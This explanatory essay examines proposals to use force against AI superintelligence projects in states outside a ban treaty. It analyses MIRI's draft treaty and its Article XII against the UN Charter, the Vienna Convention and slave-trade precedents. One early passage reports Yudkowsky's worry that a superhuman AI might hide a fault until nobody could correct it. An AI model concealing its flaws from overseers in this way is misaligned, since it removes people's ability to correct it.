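# Pre-emptive enforcement against dangerous facilities in states outside a treaty

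## Why states outside a treaty matter, and the proposal to strike their facilities

Some activities are so dangerous that one accident could harm people in every country, and states may agree by treaty to stop them. Suppose most of the major powers join such a treaty and close their own facilities, but one state stays out and starts building. That state isn't breaking the treaty, because it never joined. Yet if its facility fails, people in the treaty states will suffer as much as its own citizens. Pre-emptive enforcement means acting against the facility before it does harm, with measures ranging from export bans and sanctions to sabotage or an airstrike.

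The early cases involved nuclear facilities, such as the unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. The debate has revived over artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers want a worldwide ban on building ASI, and they say the states behind the ban might have to destroy a data centre in a country that refuses to join.

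### Parties, signatories and non-parties

A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. Under most arms-control treaties, a state signs first and is bound only when it later ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, so it is a signatory but not a party.

States end up outside treaties in other ways too. India and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in 2003 that it was leaving, but the remaining members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. The term "non-party" covers every state a treaty does not bind. Popular writing calls all such states "non-signatories", which is wrong for a case like Israel's.

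### The holdout problem

Most treaties are weaker but still worth having when one country refuses to join. If a country won't limit its coal plants, cuts by the others still reduce total emissions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that this is not true of superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. He writes that stopping one coal plant slightly reduces warming, but shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, not save 5 per cent of the victims. Even if data centres were legal only in Iceland, he argues, those would be enough to kill everyone.

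Economists call this a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Smallpox was an example, since the virus could spread again from the last country where it circulated.

The damage a single holdout does to the treaty depends on how dangerous each facility is. If ten facilities each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A treaty that closes nine of them cuts the risk to 5 per cent. If the chance is instead 90 per cent each, ten facilities make catastrophe all but certain, and closing nine still leaves a 90 per cent risk. Yudkowsky's claim that a ban must hold everywhere to accomplish anything fits the second case. Someone who believes the lower figure has good reason to value an incomplete treaty, and less reason to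 go to war with a holdout.

Incentives make the problem worse. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes a failure of coordination in which nobody gains from a machine that escapes control, but AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. A lone holdout would have no competitors, and parties that watched it pull ahead would then have a reason to leave the treaty as well.

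On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, have a page headed *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They argue that no government that understood the danger would build superintelligence, because doing so would be suicide. The one exception they allow is a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and who might be reckless enough to try. The holdout they have in mind is therefore mistaken about the odds and need not be hostile to anybody.

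The odds are exactly what people dispute. The case for high ones starts from how developers make AI systems. They do not design the finished system; they run a procedure that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until it performs well, and they cannot read off from those numbers what it will do. Yudkowsky adds that a system much cleverer than its makers might hide a fault until nobody could correct it, so humanity would get no second attempt. Others share the worry at much lower odds. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

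### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is an obstacle to any plan to attack a facility abroad. It forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. "Force" here means armed force, so the article covers a threat to bomb, even if no attack follows, but not a trade embargo.

The Charter's ban on the use of force has two accepted exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Chapter VII allows the Council to impose sanctions if it finds that a situation threatens the peace, and to authorise military action if it judges that sanctions would not suffice. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members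 (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. In practice, a facility in one of those five countries, or in the country of a close ally, is therefore safe from action under Chapter VII.

Neither exception mentions a coalition enforcing its own treaty against a state outside it. MIRI correctly cites Chapter VII as a precedent for lawful military action, but the Security Council makes the decision under Chapter VII, while the treaty's members would make it under MIRI's scheme.

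The case for self-defence, which might seem more promising, depends on whether a strike is pre-emptive or preventive. Pre-emption is the use of force against an attack that is about to happen, such as hitting enemy aircraft on the runway when they are fuelled and armed. Prevention is the use of force against a danger that may develop later. Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and the reactor had not yet started up. Most states and lawyers regard prevention as much harder to justify than pre-emption, and many reject it outright.

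Advocates of an ASI ban usually describe the action they propose as "pre-emptive". By these definitions most of it is preventive, because a half-built data centre is not an imminent attack. Some lawyers would call a danger imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. More of the proposed action would then count as pre-emptive, but this reading remains contested.

### How the proposal arose

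In March 2023 a widely signed open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every specialised chip sold. The article became famous for saying that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a large cluster of chips, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It came up at a White House press briefing soon after.

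Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even nuclear strikes. He rejected both charges, pointing out that he had proposed that states act, using conventional weapons. A more careful objection was that bombing a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcement of that treaty. He gave ground on this in a later clarification on Twitter, agreeing that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance that announced it would strike a non-signatory would be doing something "extraordinary". He cited Osirak as a precedent.

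Yudkowsky argued that the threat of force was needed because a plan that depended on every country signing voluntarily could not work. He thought a coalition prepared to strike could succeed even if Russia, for example, refused to join. He added that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

The 2025 book brought the idea to a larger audience. Yudkowsky and Soares write on its website that military force by signatory nations "may be required" if a state is determined to press ahead, and that the coalition should make this plain beforehand so that nobody miscalculates. They add that saving the human race would justify limited military action, and even a war if the other side chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

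The 2025 strike on Iran and the 1981 strike on Osirak are only loose precedents for the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the NPT when they were struck, and Israel has never joined it. Neither strike was a joint action by a treaty's members against a state outside the treaty. The strikes do show that governments will sometimes bomb a facility because they fear what it may later produce.

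In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the idea into a draft treaty. The agreement would start with the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, and other countries would join later. The draft covers "Protective Action", which includes sabotage, seizure and military action against ASI development. MIRI presents the draft as a way to avoid war. It argues that a government convinced of the danger might attack a foreign data centre with or without a treaty, so it is better to give governments inspections and ways of settling disputes first. How reassuring this is depends on the country, because for a state outside the agreement the text is also advance notice of who might attack it and why.

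Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. His essay is mainly an argument against such attacks. He writes that, even setting morality aside, individual violence could not stop superintelligence, because other researchers or companies would replace any that an attacker removed. He argues that only force that applies everywhere could stop it, and that this force should work like good law, so that people know where it will come from and what triggers it, and can avoid it by complying. A government could avoid an airstrike by not building the facility, just as a taxpayer can avoid the police by paying taxes.

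His test case is North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell its government how frightened the United States and China were, and warn that conventional weapons would destroy the site unless the government shut it down. He would stand by this threat even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

The comparison with law is useful but incomplete, because force can be predictable and avoidable and still be illegal. The taxpayer lives under a legislature with authority over everyone in the country, whereas North Korea would face a rule that other states had made without its consent. Yudkowsky calls such force "lawful" in the sense that states would apply it openly under known conditions, but he does not show that the UN Charter permits it. One commenter on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but doubted that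 this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else, since states often use violence capriciously.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty banning superintelligence exists, and no state has adopted MIRI's draft. The closest proposal in a national legislature is an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than in most definitions.

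To deal with other countries, the sponsors propose international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, and their summary does not mention force. The holdout problem has still come up in the domestic debate. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Yudkowsky says he pressed a similar point on politicians who wanted a national ban on new data centres. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without comparable rules.

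Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats, who won the November elections, will control both chambers. He would still need President Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

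The Security Council took up the subject the next day. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked it for international safeguards, and Britain's foreign secretary supported them. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejecting any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against blocs that force others to take sides. The American and Chinese positions both leave little room for coercing a state that declines to join a ban. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

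In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment does not limit what laboratories may build.

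The proposal to strike non-parties assumes that the great powers have already joined a ban and that the holdout is weaker than they are. If other countries concluded such a treaty now, over American objections, the United States would be the most important non-party.

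## The draft rule for acting against non-parties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. They offer the text as an illustration that governments would renegotiate and call many of its numbers guesses. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track AI chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules.

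Article XII, the rule on force, lets a party take "Protective Actions" against any state or group that tries to build ASI, inside or outside the agreement. According to MIRI's summary, Article I requires parties only to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against outsiders, so they have no duty to attack anyone.

Arms-control agreements often leave such threats unstated, and Scher and colleagues accept that theirs could too. They wrote the threat down because they think the agreement depends on it, and because a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it. Writing it down also let them attach conditions meant to prevent abuse. They want force available as a last resort because some leaders may continue to believe, wrongly, that ASI would benefit them.

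MIRI has also cast doubt on deterrence in *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the same month that compares the agreement to the alliance against Hitler. The essay argues that some powerful actors want ASI so badly that no threat will stop them, or at least that cautious states will fear such actors exist. The coalition would then have to make their projects physically impossible. If that is right, a government that signs should expect to use Article XII as well as threaten to.

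### When a party may act

Article XII opens by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". The drafters don't defend this legal claim, and it is far from settled whether Article 51 permits self-defence against a data centre.

A party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is breaking the draft's rules on training, chips or research in order to build or deploy ASI, or that it "imminently intends" to do so. "Imminently" here refers to the start of the work, whereas the traditional rule on pre-emption requires the attack itself to be imminent. If a government planned to start a project next week that might produce ASI in five years, a party could be allowed to act against it under MIRI's test but not under the traditional one.

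Article II of the draft defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because it would be hard to prove that a project aims to build ASI, the article presumes this of any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits. The main limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs as it trains a model. A lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models, and any training run above 10²² needs approval.

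These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that amount. They deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave room for better algorithms. That makes sense in a licensing system, where a mistake means somebody is wrongly refused a permit. But under Article XII, passing the same limit creates a presumption that someone is trying to build a machine that could kill everyone, and acting on that presumption by mistake could get people killed. The article requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, so a breach of the limit wouldn't justify an airstrike on its own, but the party that wants to strike judges whether a strike meets those conditions.

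The head of the Technical Body can also change the limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days before the council has to approve it. A project in a non-party could therefore fall under the presumption overnight, through a decision its government had no part in.

### What a party may do, and when it must stop

A party is supposed to take Protective Actions only after trying other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". In a post about countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI describes responses that escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware.

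The draft permits measures including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disablement of facilities that directly enable AI development. It defines AI hardware to include power supplies and cooling equipment, so a strike could extend beyond the computer halls. Researchers are not listed as targets, but the article does not expressly protect them.

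Parties must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because it forbids an attack likely to do excessive harm to civilians even if the mission requires it. Scher and colleagues expect little collateral damage from shutting down a data centre, though they note that many data centres are near cities.

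A party may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. The article prohibits permanent occupation but does not rule out temporary occupation.

The acting state must also publish a statement when it begins to act or as soon as security permits. In it, the state must explain its protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once the target meets them. It need not include evidence.

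The action ends if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips or other assets, or if the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The draft doesn't specify which body issues the certificate. The United States and China must both agree to a council decision, and either may veto a decision by the Technical Body. Either country could therefore block certification that its own operation had succeeded, and a target that had complied would have to prove it by giving up or destroying its equipment.

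The other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's conditions is not aggression. This matters most between the United States and China, since a strike by one near the other's border might otherwise start a war. But the promise doesn't bind the country under attack or its allies outside the agreement. It could also conflict with older commitments. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, so if the United States bombed a North Korean data centre, China would have promised both to help North Korea and not to retaliate against the United States.

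### States that leave

Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that the drafters took from older treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working towards ASI.

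The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they demand more of a departing state than any earlier withdrawal clause they readily found. They mention tougher options they left out, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for continued exposure after withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 for testing a nuclear weapon, three years after it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme. The case also shows only that leaving a treaty does not protect a country from the Security Council, not that the remaining members have a right to act by themselves. Still, a country that joins MIRI's agreement and then leaves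 has at least accepted Article XV once, unlike a country that never joined.

### A hidden cluster of a thousand chips

Suppose export controls, the coalition's first line of defence, have failed, and a non-party has put 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, in an unmarked building. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, so the chips would cost roughly $31 million. They would draw about 700 kilowatts, a small load by industry standards. The drafters judge satellites to be very good at finding clusters of 10,000 or more such chips, but only somewhat useful at 1,000.

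The drafters assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, 10,000 chips in little more than a day, and 100 chips in almost four months.

On the third day a technician defects with photographs of the racks, and by the fifth day a foreign intelligence service confirms they are genuine. If the host were a party, Article XI would give it 36 hours to acknowledge an inquiry and five days to explain itself. The council could also order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. The drafters set these short deadlines hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting. But a non-party can turn the inspectors away. Sanctions and visa bans would take months to have any effect, and a permanent member could veto action in the Security Council.

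With less than a week left, almost any party could call the situation "time-sensitive" and skip the milder measures. This would be common, because any cluster of more than about a thousand chips can reach the limit in under two weeks. The emergency exception would then cover most cases where the requirement to try milder measures first might have restrained anyone.

Photographs can also prove only that the chips exist, not that they are being used for prohibited work. The same chips can run existing AI models, which the agreement permits, and Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors will at first need physical access to tell the difference reliably. The presumption about ASI applies only to unauthorised work above the training limits, so to rely on it the party would need an informant who knew what the chips were computing, or access to the machines. Without either, it could still cite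 the cluster itself, because Article V requires parties to declare any cluster with the power of more than sixteen H100s. It would then have to show by other means that the government was aiming at ASI. The draft does not specify how strong the evidence must be, or who besides the acting state must find it credible.

If nobody acts, the host has a finished model on the twelfth day, trained with about a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3. With 2025 algorithms, the model would not be superintelligent. The drafters expect models of this size to become more capable as methods improve, so the danger would depend on when this happened. The host could also copy the model to other sites and keep the cluster running. A party that wanted to bomb the building would have to justify it by what the project was likely to produce later, and explain why sabotaging the machines or intercepting the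 next shipment of chips would not be enough.

### Who decides, and who reviews

Article XII allows "a State Party" to act, so any one member may do so, and no prior vote is required. When many governments judge the evidence separately, the most alarmed one may strike even if all the others would have waited.

The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may demand extra monitoring of the offender's AI work, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the council works by consensus, and no rule makes a member step aside when its own conduct is under review. The United States could therefore block a finding against an American strike, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Other parties would have no such protection. Only parties may complain under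 Article XI, so a non-party that had lost a data centre would need a party to complain on its behalf.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a stronger review. Its council had fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the others could outvote a state that had launched a strike. Its *Article XII* also required the council to report its findings to a conference of all the parties. The November text keeps nearly all the article's wording, but its review is weaker because it drops this report and changes the council's membership. Scher and colleagues explain that a small council can respond faster and that no AI agreement would work without both great powers. They may be right that neither would sign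 without a veto. *A Tentative Draft* states that its writers were "not well-versed in international law" and expected specialists to rework it.

Two decades earlier, around the time of the American invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane had worked on the same problem. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argued that preventive war could be justified only within an institution that held both the war's supporters and its opponents accountable for their judgements. A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to be evaluated by an impartial body after the war. That body would check whether each side's statements had been accurate and whether the force had been proportionate. Depending on its findings, either the attacker or the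 states that had opposed the attack would face sanctions. If the Security Council blocked the proposal, the state could take it to a coalition of democracies, which would conduct its own reviews.

Buchanan and Keohane also considered how a powerful state might escape punishment. It could promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggested that it place assets in escrow beforehand, as in the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. It could also veto the verdict, unless the Security Council agreed in advance to treat decisions on the reviewers' report as procedural, so that they would pass with nine votes and could not be vetoed.

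| | MIRI's earlier draft | MIRI's November 2025 draft | Buchanan and Keohane's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use force | Any one party | Any one party | The Security Council or, if it blocks the action, a coalition of democracies |
| Who reviews it | A council of 15 states | The United States and China | An impartial body |
| Can the attacker block the verdict? | Not alone | Yes, if it is the United States or China | No, if the vote counts as procedural |
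| Penalty for wrongly opposing force | None | None | Sanctions |

The scheme's steps before an attack would take too long in the case of the hidden cluster, since no state could negotiate a contract and argue its case at the UN in a week. But a review after the attack wouldn't delay it. A treaty could let a party act at once and still require it to hand its evidence to independent judges, with money already set aside for the victims in case the judges ruled against it. So while urgency explains why the draft lets one state act alone, it doesn't explain why the United States and China should judge themselves.

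The invasion of Iraq shows why an outside judge matters. Buchanan and Keohane noted that nine months after the invasion began, the United States had shown neither that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction nor that there had been good reason to believe it did. Under Article XII, a government in that position would have met its duty to explain itself by publishing a statement of its purpose and targets.

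They also recalled the political scientist I. L. Claude's defence of the Security Council's veto, which he compared to a fuse in an electrical circuit. When the great powers sharply disagree, the veto stops the Council from acting, which makes war between them less likely. MIRI's draft puts the veto after the strike. Either great power can attack without the other's agreement, and each can then block the judgement.

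Steven Lee (2005), in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, objected to Buchanan and Keohane's scheme because good procedures do not show how a target could be liable for aggression it has not yet committed. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane themselves came to doubt the part of their scheme in which a coalition of democracies would authorise force. They were more sympathetic to arrangements in which a state chooses in advance which other states may intervene on its territory, and in what circumstances. They had coups and atrocities in mind, but the idea would suit an AI agreement whose members accepted enforcement against themselves. It does not support force against a country that never made such a choice.

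### The precedents

Scher and colleagues give four examples to show that Article XII has a basis in practice. The first is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which leaves the decision to act to the Security Council. The others are the Stuxnet attack, the treatment of Iraq in the 1990s and the bombing of Iran in 2025.

Stuxnet was malicious software that wrecked many of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together, but neither government openly claimed the attack or defended it as lawful. The attack shows that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but it is a poor model for an article that requires the attacker to publish what it is doing and why.

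The case of Iraq had a stronger legal basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. They argued that earlier Council resolutions authorized the strikes, but Russia and China disagreed. Neither side claimed that members of a weapons treaty could enforce it against a state that had not joined it.

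In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. The NPT, to which Iran belonged, has no equivalent of Article XII. When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, the agency's board reports the breach to the Security Council.

None of these cases involved a treaty that authorised its members to attack a non-party. The drafters write in their introduction to the articles that precedents show that governments can take a measure, not that it will work, and the examples are still useful by that standard. But Article XII also describes self-defence as a right that rests on "longstanding precedent", and relies on that right to justify force against countries that have not consented to the agreement. Examples of states doing something similar do not establish that those states had a right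 to do it.

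## Whether a state that never joined can be bound

A treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it, unless that state consents. This rule is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties. If the United States, China and a hundred other countries agreed to keep training runs below 10²⁴ operations, a country outside the agreement could carry out a run ten times that size without breaking it.

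A non-party can accept a particular duty without joining the whole treaty, but Article 35 requires it to do so expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to confer, because Article 36 presumes consent unless the non-party objects. A coalition could therefore offer a non-party the use of approved AI services with safety conditions attached, but it could not impose those conditions on a country that declined the offer. Once a non-party has accepted a duty, Article 37 normally requires its consent before the parties can change that duty. A non-party that had agreed in writing to MIRI's limit on training runs would not automatically be bound by a lower limit set later by the Coalition Technical Body.

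The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, so it is not a party. American officials still accept that many of the convention's rules bind their country as customary law, which Article 38 recognises as a separate source of duties.

### Why the parties cannot license an attack

Governments can waive some of their own state's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but they cannot waive another state's. In 2000 the members of the African Union agreed that the Union could intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. That agreement gives the Union no power over countries outside it.

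Under Article 103 of the Charter, a UN member's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other treaty. The parties' promise in MIRI's draft treaty not to treat a strike as aggression would therefore not make the strike lawful. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention goes further and makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. When the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, drafted the article in the 1960s, one of its examples was a treaty contemplating an unlawful use of force. Article 44 does not allow anyone to remove the offending clause and keep the rest, so the inspections and chip limits would be void too.

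The drafters can avoid this result if Article XII only restates a right of self-defence that every state already has. The article would still help the parties know what to expect of one another, but it would add nothing to their rights against a non-party.

A threat of force cannot supply the missing consent either. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state concluded because of a threat or use of force that violated the Charter. If North Korea joined only to escape an unlawful threat to bomb its data centre, its signature would not bind it. Economic pressure does not void a treaty under Article 52, because the states that negotiated the convention chose to leave it out.

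### Slave ships and the right to seize them

Britain faced a holdout problem after it banned the slave trade in 1807, because ships under other flags could continue it. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman 2006) describes how Robert Thorpe, the colony's chief judge, tried to make the ban nearly universal by arguing that slave traders, like pirates, were enemies of mankind, so any country could seize them. The court at Freetown condemned more than two hundred Spanish ships before British officials lost confidence in his theory. In 1815 a senior admiralty lawyer told the foreign secretary that no English court had ever recognised a right to seize genuinely Spanish slavers.

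The leading case is the High Court of Admiralty's *Le Louis* (1817), about a French ship that left Martinique in January 1816 to buy slaves. A British cutter captured it off what is now Liberia, after a fight in which the French crew killed eight British sailors and wounded twelve. To keep the ship, the Crown's lawyers argued that France had promised Britain by treaty to end the slave trade, so the court should presume that French law now prohibited it unless the owners showed otherwise. They added that people who had killed to protect a criminal business had no claim to the court's help.

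The judge, Sir William Scott, gave the ship back. He held that all states have an equal right to sail the high seas, and that only a country at war may stop and search another's ships. A good purpose did not give Britain that right in peacetime, he said, and he warned against "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force". France had made Britain a promise about the trade, so it was not a complete outsider, but it had not given Britain permission to board its ships.

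Helfman reads Scott's reasoning as applying only so long as the slave trade did not endanger Britain's own security. The victims were African, and Britain was acting for their sake. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say a foreign project could kill people in their own countries, so they could accept *Le Louis* and still claim a right to defend themselves.

From 1815 Britain worked harder to obtain consent, and paid for some of it. It gave Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 for past seizures, as part of treaties in which the two countries agreed to restrict or abandon the slave trade. Each treaty created courts with judges from both sides, which could condemn a ship but had to hand its crew to their own government. Helfman credits Thorpe's seizures with forcing the slaving powers to negotiate. The seizures probably helped, but Spain and Portugal were also under pressure because they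 had just relied on Britain to drive out Napoleon.

A similar problem arose in December 2002, when Spanish warships working with American intelligence stopped a North Korean vessel carrying fifteen Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States had to let the missiles go because no treaty prohibited the sale. It then negotiated boarding agreements with countries that register many of the world's merchant ships, beginning with Liberia in 2004. That agreement lets each side presume it has permission to board if the other does not answer a request within two hours. Like Britain, the United States had found that it could act quickly and still have consent if it obtained that consent beforehand.

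Britain sometimes acted without another state's consent. An 1839 Act, reproduced in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*, a collection of naval statutes, allowed British officers to seize Portuguese slave ships and British courts to try the ships as if they belonged to British subjects. Even with no slaves on board, shackles, an unusually large boiler or more drinking water than the crew needed were enough evidence, unless the owner proved that the equipment had a lawful use. Nobody could sue the officers afterwards. The Act inferred a purpose from equipment because waiting for better proof might mean acting too late. MIRI's presumption that a large unauthorised training run is an attempt at ASI follows the same reasoning. Parliament repealed the powers over Portuguese ships in 1842, the year Portugal signed a new treaty.

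In an 1826 treaty with Britain, Brazil agreed that slave trading by its subjects would count as piracy from three years after ratification. When Brazil ended the two countries' joint courts in 1845, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which allowed British courts to try Brazilian slavers instead. The British government said it was only exercising its rights under the 1826 treaty. The historian Leslie Bethell writes in *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) that Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, cared more than his predecessor about at least the "façade of legality". From 1849 the British navy also acted inside Brazilian waters, and the trade had ended by 1853, according to a timeline on pdavis.nl.

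British politicians were still arguing about the Act when they repealed it in 1869. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, Earl Russell told the House of Lords that the seizures in Brazilian waters, not a change of opinion in Brazil, had stopped the trade. He had led governments that kept the Act in force, so he was not a neutral judge of its success. Lord Cairns, a former law officer, thought Brazil had broken its treaty but that Britain had no right to respond by seizing Brazilian ships. He worried that other countries might use the precedent against Britain. Five years earlier, he had said that Britain would never have dared to pass such a law against a country whose strength it feared. Russell and Cairns could both have been right, since the seizures could have stopped the trade even if they were unlawful.

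### When a treaty rule becomes custom

Custom is law that develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe they are legally required to. It can bind a state that has signed nothing, so a widely accepted ban on ASI might eventually bind a non-party. In 1969 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, made this difficult to establish. West Germany had signed but not ratified a convention on dividing the seabed, and Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention's rule still bound it as custom. The court disagreed by eleven votes to six. It required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

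For a ban on ASI, those states would include any country with the chips and researchers to build it. If one of them refused to join, its refusal would be evidence that no custom existed. Even if a custom did develop, a state that had openly and consistently objected while it was forming could usually claim an exemption. The NPT has been in force since 1970 and nearly every country belongs to it, yet few lawyers would say that customary law now forbids India or Pakistan from possessing nuclear weapons.

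Some rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, are peremptory norms, which bind even states that object to them. A ban on building ASI would become one only if the community of states recognised it as such, and states have not even agreed that building ASI is unlawful. A supporter of a ban might still argue that it belongs in this group because ASI could kill everyone.

### The duty to prevent harm in other countries

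A state that refuses to sign an AI treaty still has a broader duty to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. In the 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, when the harm is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The ICJ later stated more generally that a state must use all available means to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

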